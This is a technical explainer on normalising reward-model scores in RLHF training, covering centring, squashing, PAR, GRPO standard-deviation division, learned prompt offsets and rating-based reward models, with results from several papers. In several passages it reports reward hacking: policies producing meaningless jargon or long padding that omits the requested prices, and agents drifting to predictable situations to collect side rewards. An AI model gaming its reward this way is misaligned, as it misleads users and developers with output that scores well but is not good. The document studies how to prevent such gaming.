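The penalty makes the model better at hard pairs and worse at easy ones, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Hong and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile because accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well the resulting policy performs, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it at all. Their λ = 0 model was Skywork's own release rather than one they trained, so other differences in training could have contributed to the gains on hard pairs. But the model with the smallest penalty scored almost the same on hard pairs as the λ = 0 model, and the gains grew steadily as the penalty increased.

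They then trained a small policy with the λ = 0.001 model and another with Skywork's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, the length-corrected win rate was 9.02% with the penalty and 8.41% without. They report this as a 7% increase, which is a relative figure; the difference is 0.6 percentage points. More strikingly, the average response shrank from 2,180 to 1,337 (in AlpacaEval's length units) with no loss in win rate. The ordinary reward model had apparently rewarded a lot of padding.

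Some methods described as "normalisation" do not rescale the scores themselves. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, rescale how strongly each preference pair updates the reward model, which does not directly affect the zero point or range of the scores.

### Squashing brings the offset back

A linear map keeps equal gaps between scores equal, but an S-shaped function shrinks gaps far from zero more than gaps near it, because it is steep near zero and almost flat far away. For example, the explanations that scored 6 and 4 are 2 points apart, as are the limericks that scored 1 and −1. After the logistic function, the explanations are about 0.016 apart and the limericks about 0.46, a gap about 30 times as large. With tanh, the ratio is about 2,300.

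With β = 0.1, training on these squashed scores multiplies the odds of the better limerick by about 100 and the odds of the better explanation by only 1.17. Squashing stops the offsets from cancelling out, so these arbitrary products of the network's training determine which prompts the policy learns most from. If the network had happened to give the explanations 5 points less and the limericks 5 points more, training would have concentrated on the explanations instead.

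Centring the score, by subtracting a reference score for the same prompt before squashing, solves this problem because the reference contains the same offset. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that squashing uncentred scores produced a worse policy than training on raw scores. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared centred and uncentred versions of tanh and the logistic function, and the centred versions performed better every time.

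### Why developers limit the scores at all

Squashing is delicate, but one reason to use it instead of raw scores is to keep training stable. Both groups used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score a response will receive, and uses this prediction as the baseline. The critic learns by minimising its squared error, so scores ten times as large produce a loss a hundred times as large, and a few extreme scores can dominate it. When the critic predicts badly, the advantages are unreliable, and updates then move the policy a long way in poor directions.

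Fu and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds the variance of the total reward if every token's reward is between −1 and 1. The bound is 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is a discount factor for later rewards. They set γ to 0.999, which makes the bound 1,000,000, so the theorem explains very little about their experiments. But a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, which is far below the variance of 38 for the six raw scores in the example.

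The other reason is reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good. Fu and colleagues give examples from training on raw scores. One policy, asked for slides on the use of computer chips in aerospace, produced a meaningless string of impressive technical words. Another, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, described the beaches at length and gave no prices.

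Very high scores are the least reliable. Fu and colleagues converted scores into the probability of beating a response from the starting model, then compared this with how often a judge preferred the policy's response. The two agreed fairly well up to a predicted probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. Above that, the predicted probability kept rising, but the judge's preference for the policy's responses did not rise to match. If increasing the lead from 5 points to 10 still raises the reward a lot, training pushes the policy toward the scores where the reward model is least reliable.

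### The log-sigmoid of centred scores

Wang and colleagues derive their formula from a definition of success. They call a response good if it would beat a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is

P(good) = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference's score. They want a policy that produces good responses but otherwise resembles the starting model, so they multiply each response's starting probability by P(good)^(1/β). With β = 1, this gives the distribution that one would get by sampling from the starting model and keeping each response with the probability that it is good.

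Training on a score u under the KL penalty uses the factor e^(u/β) instead, and the two factors match if

u = log P(good) = log σ(r − r_ref)

This function is nearly a straight line far below the reference and nearly flat far above it. Responses 4 and 2 points below the reference end up 1.89 apart, while responses 2 and 4 points above it end up 0.11 apart. Training therefore rewards improving a bad response far more than improving an already good one by the same amount.

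Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores are 2.3 points apart, so with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten. Training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it.

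If the reference is too low, scores flatten out too early, and if it is too high, the transformation does almost nothing. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, because a polite refusal is harmless enough even though it isn't useful. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and aimed for a reference that 85% of them score below. To avoid sampling again for each new prompt, they trained two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores, and calculated the 85% point from a bell curve with those values.

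The experiments used conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with a reward model of 220 million parameters and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They covered many values of β and compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, because the transformation shrinks the gaps between scores and a comparison at a single β would partly measure the strength of the KL penalty. The transformed scores gave higher win rates at every distance, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small one, so it may share some of its mistakes, but PaLM 2 gives a more independent check.

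Transforming the scores also reduced the policies' use of tricks learned from raw scores, such as turning answers into lists and sending people to a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Centring alone made no difference, as the algebra of the offset predicts, and results improved only when the scores were both centred and squashed.

### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues use the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples one or more reference responses from the starting model and averages the policy's predicted chance of beating each:

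PAR score = average of σ(r − r_ref) over the references

The result always lies between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so most of the centred scores are near zero, where the logistic function is steepest and learning is fastest. As the policy improves, its scores move to a flatter part of the curve. Unlike the log-sigmoid, the logistic function also flattens for low scores. Responses that score 4 and 2 points below the reference end up only 0.10 apart, so PAR gives less incentive to improve the very worst responses.

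For the main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The judge was another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting model for AlpacaEval 2.0, and grades from 0 to 10 for MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations.

| Scores used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
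| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardised | 0.0% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid of centred scores | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Min-max, 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Training on raw, standardised or clipped scores ruined the policy, which produced long responses that almost never won. The gap between standardising and min-max rescaling is surprising because both are linear. Apart from drift in the running statistics, they can change the best policy only through the effective β. Fu and colleagues used the same weak KL penalty for every method in this comparison, with a coefficient of 0.005. If raw scores span 20 points, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 has the same effect as raising that coefficient to 0.1. Standardising leaves scores more spread out than min-max rescaling does,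 by a factor of three in the six-response example. In a separate test on raw scores, Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 alone improved the win rate.

The shape of the function probably matters less than the table suggests. Min-max rescaling, and to some extent PAR, may have won partly because they strengthened the KL penalty. The log-sigmoid's poor result is hard to interpret for the same reason, since Wang and colleagues had tuned β and obtained good results. Still, PAR kept its win rate during a second pass through the data, while the win rate for min-max rescaling fell, which suggests some benefit from flattening the scores near the top.

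Clipping also bounds the scores, but it failed with limits set one standard deviation either side of the mean. A likely explanation is that the limits moved, since a rise in the policy's scores raises the mean and therefore the ceiling. A fixed ceiling of 5 points did reduce reward hacking.

A second set of experiments compared PAR only with raw scores, on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With PPO, the larger Gemma2-9B's win rate eventually fell to zero with raw scores but not with PAR. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed similarly with raw scores but stayed above 60% with PAR. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt. Qwen3-4B's win rate with GRPO reached about 84% with raw scores and about 81% with PAR. This fits the idea that PAR helps largely by protecting the critic.

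Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons by hand and preferred the PAR policy's response about 70% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. They did not judge the policies trained on raw scores, so this is stronger evidence that the automatic judge is reliable than that PAR works better. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best policy found during training. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

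### Adding several rewards

A developer who wants a policy to be both helpful and harmless may have a separate reward model for each. If the helpfulness scores typically vary by 10 points and the harmlessness scores by 1, their sum will mostly reflect helpfulness. Probably the best argument for standardising both sets of scores first is that they then vary by similar amounts, so the developer can weight each quality by how much it should count.

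But a common scale doesn't stop a high score on one quality from compensating for a low score on another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. In raw points above the references, the first response gets 2.2 + 2.2 and the second gets −0.2 + 4.6. Both total 4.4, even though the second response is more likely than not to fail on the first quality.

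Adding the log-sigmoid scores fixes this. Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying probabilities, so the total is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on both qualities, if the two judgements are independent. That probability is 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second, so with β = 1 training favours the first by a factor of 1.8. The independence assumption is questionable, because misunderstanding the prompt could make a response both unhelpful and harmful. But the total still penalises a serious failure on either quality when the assumption is only roughly true.

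Wang and colleagues compared this sum of transformed scores with weighted sums of raw scores, trying nine weights and keeping the best. They measured the share of responses that beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better in PPO training and in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. With one reward model, a strictly increasing map can't change the best-of-n choice, but transforming two scores before adding them can. Best-of-n also had little reward hacking to prevent, so most of the gain there must have come from the better way of combining the scores.

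### Is any particular range needed?

Training doesn't need scores to be in any particular range. PAR scores run from 0 to 1. Doubling them and subtracting 1 would put them between −1 and +1, and doubling β as well would leave the best policy exactly the same. Tanh and the logistic function also differ mostly in scale, because tanh(z/2) = 2σ(z) − 1. The reference the developer subtracts, the steepness of the curve and where it flattens do make a difference. Fu and colleagues leave open which steepness is best.

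A fixed range is convenient for people who read the scores and for software that requires them to be within certain limits. Changing the range means converting every other number on the same scale, not just β. Suppose a developer deducts 1 point from any response that is cut off. That deduction is 5% of the range if raw scores run from −8 to 12, but if it isn't converted, it becomes 10% on a scale from 0 to 10 and 50% on a scale from −1 to +1.

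## What changes when scores are normalised separately for each prompt?

A formula that adjusts each score using the other scores for the same prompt can remove the prompt offset, which a single formula applied to each score alone cannot do. Many training methods already have these scores because they sample several responses to each prompt.

### The other responses as a baseline

Take the three explanations of the blue sky, which scored 12, 6 and 4, and the three limericks, which scored 1, −1 and −8. A leave-one-out baseline compares each response with the mean of the others for the same prompt. The two weaker explanations average 5, so the best one gets an advantage of 12 − 5 = 7. GRPO instead subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

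A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

| Method | Sky, A | Sky, B | Sky, C | Limerick, A | Limerick, B | Limerick, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −8 |
| Leave-one-out | 7 | −2 | −5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | −8 |
| Minus the group mean | 4.67 | −1.33 | −3.33 | 3.67 | 1.67 | −5.33 |
| GRPO | 1.37 | −0.39 | −0.98 | 0.95 | 0.43 | −1.38 |

Every leave-one-out advantage is exactly 1.5 times the score minus the group mean. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the short proof. If b is the mean of the other G − 1 scores, the whole group sums to r + (G − 1)b, so

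r − mean = r − (r + (G − 1)b) / G = ((G − 1) / G) × (r − b)

This matters because a baseline is only sure to leave the average update unchanged if it doesn't depend on the response it is subtracted from. The leave-one-out baseline meets that condition. The group mean includes the response's own score, but the formula shows that this only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which is 7/8 for groups of eight. A slightly larger training step makes up for it.

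The argument assumes that a response's score doesn't depend on the other responses in its group. Some developers break this assumption by adding a bonus for responses that differ from the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. With two responses per prompt, both get the same bonus, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Two different good answers then get zero advantages, just as two copies of one good answer would. In larger groups part of the bonus remains, a third of its intended weight with four responses and three sevenths with eight.

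One experiment used survey questions, where the policy's answers should vary as much as people's opinions do. Group-mean centring with two responses per question made the policy collapse onto the majority answer, and its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Crediting each response with its effect on the whole group's score instead reduced the error to 0.08.

### What disappears along with the offset

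Adding 100 to every score for a prompt also adds 100 to the mean, so the centred scores stay the same. Centring removes the offset, whatever its size, and nobody has to estimate it. In the table, the best limerick now ranks above two of the explanations.

Normalising scores separately for each prompt removes information about the overall quality of the responses. Suppose a judge with a consistent scale grades three essays on one topic 2, 3 and 4, and three on another topic 8, 9 and 10. Both groups become −1, 0 and 1, so the best essay in each group gets the same advantage. That is fine for reinforcement learning, because making the least bad response more likely is still an improvement. But the centred scores average zero in every group, so they can't show whether the policy has improved or which prompts it handles badly. Keeping every response that scores above zero would accept at least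 one response from each group whose scores vary, however poor the whole group was.

Training does lose something when all the responses get the same score. If eight attempts at a maths problem all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. With pass-or-fail scores and a pass rate of p, the probability of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

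When every attempt at a prompt gets the same score, normalising within the group turns all the scores to zero, so they provide no training signal. If each attempt passes with probability p, this happens in under 1% of groups of eight when p is 50%, but in 66% when p is 5%. Big-Math is a collection of 215,608 problems with a record of how often Llama 3.1 8B solved each one in 64 attempts. Based on those solve rates, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would have identical scores. A GRPO variant called DAPO discards such groups and samples more prompts to replace them. Graded scores rarely tie exactly, so this problem mostly affects pass-or-fail scores.

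### Separately generated reference responses

The baseline can also be the average score of reference responses that the developer generates separately, usually with the starting model before training. PAR and the log-sigmoid method centre scores on references before squashing them, but centring alone removes the offset.

The reference average stays fixed as the policy improves, while the group mean rises. If the references average 4 and the policy's responses later score 7, 8 and 9, subtracting the group mean gives −1, 0 and 1, but subtracting the reference average gives 3, 4 and 5. The second set shows that the policy now scores about 4 points higher on this prompt than the starting model did. References also work with methods that sample only one response per prompt and so have no group to average.

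However, those 4 points act as a new constant, which makes individual updates noisier unless a critic learns to predict it. Estimating the starting model's mean score from a small set of references also introduces error. If the model's scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 3 points, a single reference will typically miss their true mean by about 3 points, and the average of 16 references will miss it by about 0.75. Reusing the same references keeps the same error throughout training.

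The zero point also depends on how well the starting model handles the prompt. A response that matches the reference scores zero whether the reference is very good or very bad, which makes these scores awkward for selecting responses from a pool that spans many prompts.

### A learned offset

In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues train the reward model to predict the offset, so they don't need references. They had noticed in commercial products that RLHF made language models favour one format whatever format the prompt asked for, and they traced this to the offset.

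On this account, the problem starts with a lack of variety among the responses compared for each prompt. If a prompt asks for a technical article, annotators compare only technical articles. A network that reads the prompt and response together may then associate the offset with the article format instead of the prompt. When the policy later answers a request for an advertisement with a technical article, the article may receive a high offset and outscore a proper advertisement.

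This is worse than an ordinary offset because it differs between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove it. If one response is an article and the other seven are advertisements, the article's score stays just as far above theirs.

Their method gives the reward model a second output, C, which it computes at the last token of the prompt, before it reads any of the response. They then add a term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

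0.05 × [(r_chosen − C)² + (r_rejected − C)²]

C is trained to predict the average score of responses to a given prompt. It is later subtracted from the reward model's scores for the policy's responses to that prompt.

However, C depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it cannot change the order of two responses to the same prompt. Any cure for the format bias has to come from what the extra term does while the reward model is learning. The part in square brackets equals

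2 × (midpoint of the two scores − C)² + ½ × (r_chosen − r_rejected)²

Once C matches the midpoint, only the penalty on the gap between the two scores remains. For a single pair in isolation, this penalty balances the Bradley-Terry loss when the gap is about 2.1 points, whereas ordinary training would keep widening the gap. The method may therefore work mainly by limiting extreme scores.

For a first test, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in 20 formats and trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The ordinary reward model scored technical articles far above other formats, and the new one brought the formats' averages closer together. When a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the ordinary model gave a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15. The new model correctly scored the advertisement higher, giving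 it −4.19 and the technical article −5.76. But when a prompt asked for a journal entry about stargazing, the ordinary model already ranked the technical article last of five, so the bias doesn't affect every prompt.

They then trained reward models on a public preference dataset and used them to train policies. The table also includes a version that corrects for length by giving the reward model separate outputs for quality and length.

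| Test | Ordinary | Learned offset | Learned offset and length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: MMLU (knowledge) | 43.8 | 43.8 | 45.9 |
| Policy: DROP (reading) | 29.5 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Policy: BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.7 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Policy: TruthfulQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 38.8 |
| Policy: MT-Bench (conversation) | 3.09 | 2.98 | 3.67 |
| Reward model: chat pairs | 89.7 | 74.0 | 88.2 |
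| Reward model: hard chat pairs | 41.9 | 34.4 | 45.4 |

By itself, the learned offset has mixed effects on the policy and makes the reward model much less accurate on chat. Combining it with a length correction works better, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the offset. Most of these benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't show whether the policy had stopped writing articles when asked for advertisements. The reward models were also weak, since even the ordinary one scored below chance on the hard chat pairs.

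### Dividing by the standard deviation

Centring doesn't change the spread of scores, but GRPO then divides by each group's standard deviation, so every group whose scores vary ends up with a standard deviation of 1. For example, suppose one group of three responses scores 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both have a mean of 0.5, and their standard deviations are 0.408 and 0.0408. After centring and division, both groups become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the original scores in the first were ten times as far apart.

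Dividing each prompt's scores by their spread is useful if the spread is arbitrary, as when a reward model scores poems closer together than arithmetic answers only because annotators disagree more about poems. But if the responses to one prompt really do differ more in quality than the responses to another, dividing removes that difference too.

If the KL penalty is a separate term, dividing the scores by each prompt's standard deviation also changes the effective β from prompt to prompt. As training makes the responses more alike, the standard deviation usually shrinks, so the penalty becomes weaker relative to the scores.

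The biggest danger is that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise. If a judge's grades vary by 0.05 at random, three equally good responses can score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and division makes these differences as influential as a real difference between 0 and 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in a prompt's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's scores. With the same amount of noise, a standard deviation ten times smaller therefore makes the bound a hundred times larger.

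Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small bonuses. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but each earns a bonus for good behaviour along the way, from 0.001 to 0.008 in equal steps. After division, the attempt with the largest bonus has an advantage of 1.53, so a difference of a few thousandths of a point strongly influences training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this failure in agents that rarely succeed at long tasks and also earn a small reward for accurate predictions. The agents settled into situations that were easy to predict. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoided the catastrophic version of the failure.

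### The extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts

For pass-or-fail scores, the effect of division has an exact formula. If the policy passes with probability p, the average score is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The average update after centring is ∇p, the direction that increases the pass rate fastest. With a large group, division changes it to

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

A small gain in a prompt's pass rate p therefore counts 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as much as it would without division by the standard deviation. This weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Because the weight is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, training in effect maximises the average of that function instead of the average pass rate. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 5% to 10% increases the function nearly twice as much as raising it from 50% to 55%.

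Hard prompts still don't dominate training, because ∇p tends to be small when nearly every attempt fails. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, measure the total push from a prompt by adding up the sizes of its advantages, which gives 2G√(p(1 − p)). For groups of eight attempts, the total is 8 at a pass rate of 50% and 3.5 at 5%, so the easier prompt gets 2.3 times the push of the harder one. Without division by the standard deviation, the totals would be 4 and 0.76, and the ratio would be 5.3.

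Small groups weaken the effect further. Unless all eight answers in a group get the same score, the group has between one and seven passes, so dividing by the standard deviation multiplies its advantages by between 2 and 3. Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the training signal on Big-Math would go to problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90%. With very large groups, division raises that share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, it rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

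### Does dividing help?

Zichen Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts is a bias, and removed the division by the standard deviation. They called their version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Their objection is mathematically correct if the goal is the highest average pass rate, because a one-point gain in pass rate should then count equally on every prompt.

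But optimising the right objective doesn't guarantee the fastest progress. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend division on these grounds in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. Where the objective is sharply curved, a long step can overshoot, so the safe step length is inversely proportional to the curvature. For a simplified policy whose questions each have one correct answer, they prove that the curvature near the current policy is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's pass rate. Prompts with pass rates near 0% or 100% can therefore take longer steps safely, and dividing by √(p(1 − p)) lengthens their steps.

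The proof that GRPO converges faster also assumes exact gradients and prompts that don't interfere with each other. In real training runs, the gradients for different prompts were nearly independent at first but became less so as training continued.

The comparison covers three methods, all of which subtract the prompt's mean score. One then divides by each prompt's own standard deviation, one divides by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, and one doesn't divide. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation is an important control because it changes the overall step size without treating prompts differently. The table shows final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The smaller model's results are for school maths problems, and the larger model's are for problems of which it could already solve 68% before training.

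| Model and problems | Per prompt | Whole batch | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K easy | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K hard | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH level 2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, mostly solved | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

For the small model, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked best every time, even though Ge and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best without division. Its lead over dividing by a single standard deviation shared by all prompts was only 1 to 3 points, and the standard deviation between runs was roughly 0.5 to 1.3 points. For the larger model, the differences were within the noise. In most of its groups, every answer got the same score and so gave no training signal, and the other groups had similar pass rates, so division changed little. Choosing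 prompts in proportion to their recent standard deviation helped more, raising accuracy to 87.1%, because it avoids using samples on problems that the policy always or never solves.

In a separate run on harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 6 points higher on a mathematics competition benchmark with division than without it, but this was a single run on a small test.

Bay and Yearick also found an advantage for division in their simulation, where the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average pass rate of 99% with division and 88% without it. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so learning one could not interfere with learning another. Division also makes every non-silent update at least twice as large, which may explain part of the faster progress.

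All this evidence concerns pass-or-fail scores. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned division off for writing and instruction-following tasks, where each response gets a score between 0 and 1 from a mixture of checklists, an overall grade and automatic checks. The four policies they trained this way improved by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five benchmarks. These gains show that training can work without division, but not that it works better, because all the main runs left it out. Only one diagnostic run directly supports leaving it out.

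Even so, they were probably right to leave it out. If eight pass-or-fail scores aren't all the same, their standard deviation is at least 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies them by at most about 3. Graded scores have no such minimum. The group with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 gets multiplied by 24.5, and smaller differences would be multiplied by more. For graded scores, dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch seems a reasonable compromise, because it sets the overall scale without enlarging trivial differences on individual prompts.

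### Ranks and quantiles

Ranking discards the relative spacing of the scores in a group, which division preserves. Responses that score 0, 0.01 and 1 get ranks 1, 2 and 3, and so do responses that score 0, 0.99 and 1. Ranking protects training from a few extremely high scores, but it treats near-ties as real differences. With two responses per prompt, division has the same effect as ranking because, as Gao and colleagues point out, it keeps only the sign of the difference, so a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 100.

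Quantiles are finer because they rank a response against many references from the starting model. A response that outscores 48 of 64 references has a quantile of 0.75. The quantile stays the same if all of a prompt's scores are shifted, stretched or squashed in the same way, as long as their order doesn't change. PAR is a smooth version of the quantile. When the gaps between scores are wide, σ(r − r_ref) is close to 0 or 1 for each reference, so the PAR score is close to the fraction of references that the response beats.

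Quantiles also make it easy to calculate Z, the sum in the formula for the best policy that is infeasible to compute with raw scores. If there are no ties, the quantiles of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(q/β) dq = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

With β = 1, Z is about 1.72 for every prompt, so training can target the optimal probability of a single response without needing a second response to cancel Z.

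The disadvantage is that quantiles measure rarity instead of quality. If the starting model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the correct answer scores only about 0.01 above the best wrong one. If all its responses to a prompt are almost equally good, their quantiles still run from 0 to 1.

### Normalising several rewards separately

When a response has several rewards, a developer can add them and then normalise the total within the group, or normalise each reward within the group and then add the results. Suppose each group has two responses, and a response can earn one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. In the first group, one response earns nothing and the other earns only the format point, so the totals are 0 and 1. In the second group, one earns nothing and the other earns both points, so the totals are 0 and 2. Normalising the totals gives −1 and 1 in both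 groups. Normalising each reward first gives −1 and 1 in the first group but −2 and 2 in the second, so earning both points counts for more than earning one.

*GDPO* (2026) tests this approach by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
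| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division, the policy learned to answer correctly but never learned the format. So removing division can harm training when there are several rewards, even if it is harmless with one.

Normalising each reward separately has a weakness, because it gives every reward that varies within a group of responses the same influence, however little it varies. If two responses get politeness scores of 0.50 and 0.51, that difference counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, unless the developer gives politeness a smaller weight.

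## Can a score from 0 to 10 be given a fixed meaning?

Subtracting each prompt's mean removes the prompt offset, but it also removes the difference in average score between a good set of responses and a bad one. For an 8 to mean the same thing on every prompt, the developer has to tie the scale to something outside the reward model, such as human ratings, comparisons between responses to different prompts, or written instructions to a judge that grades each response by itself.

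### Training on human ratings

A reward model trained by regression learns to predict annotators' ratings by minimising the squared error. This fixes the level of its scores, which training on comparisons does not determine.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on whether this makes the model worse at ranking. Annotators first rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which of the two responses to each prompt was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The table shows how 70-billion-parameter reward models scored on RewardBench.

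| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points on RewardBench. This difference means little, because the researchers also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report. The training data also differ somewhat, because the researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference overall. Still, training on ratings seems to lower ranking accuracy little, if at all.

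In return, each score has a meaning, with 4 for a perfectly helpful response, 3 for a mostly helpful one and 0 for an unhelpful one. The model's predictions typically stay between 0 and 4, so multiplying them by 2.5 gives a scale from 0 to 10 with the same meaning. Wang and colleagues recommend such models for filtering training data with an absolute threshold, but they base this on how the models work and don't test a threshold.

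After further training on comparisons, a model's scores no longer follow this scale. The most accurate model in the study, at 94.1%, was trained first on the helpfulness ratings and then on weighted comparisons. Its weights were then pushed further in the direction that the comparisons had moved them. Its scores for RewardBench responses ran from −33.50 to 2.65, and a response at −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one. This is the NVIDIA model that gave "1+1=2" a score of −3.28, which is close to the top of its range.

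Ratings are coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A model trained on ratings with squared error also learns to predict the average. If responses of a certain kind get a 4 half the time and a 0 half the time, the best prediction is 2, the same as for a response that everybody finds mediocre.

A rating also measures how well a response does what its prompt asked. "1+1=2" and a flawless proof of a hard theorem can both be perfectly helpful, so both can get a 4. This standard is sensible for rejecting bad answers, but not for finding the most impressive ones.

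### Ordered levels

Squared error treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although nobody knows whether annotators see these steps as equal. Ordinal regression instead uses only the order of the levels during training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied it in *WildReward* to satisfaction levels they inferred from ordinary conversations.

Their source was WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had a language model read each user's next message and infer how satisfied the user was with the previous response. "You calculated the last step wrong" counts as a correction, for example, and "Thanks, this solves it" as clear satisfaction. In a first sample of 10,000 messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. After recovering some positive examples from the neutral group and discarding the rest of it, they had about 186,000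 training examples at four levels:

1. explicit rejection
2. error correction
3. positive engagement
4. explicit satisfaction

The reward model answers three yes-or-no questions about each response: is its level above 1, above 2 and above 3? The score adds up the probabilities of "yes":

score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This is the expected level, since the probabilities imply a 10% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 50% of level 3 and 10% of level 4. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the three correct answers. For a response labelled 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9, or about 0.72.

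Peng and colleagues consider it an advantage that this loss doesn't assume equal steps between levels. But the final formula does assume equal steps, because each of the three probabilities can add at most 1 point.

The scale is fixed to how users react, which doesn't always match quality. Users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers looked for such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. This correction largely determined where refusals fell on the scale. Without it, the smaller of their two models preferred a refusal to a dangerous prompt in only 28.5% of test pairs, compared with 90.4% with it. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless prompt was higher without the correction, at 97.0% compared with 72.0%.

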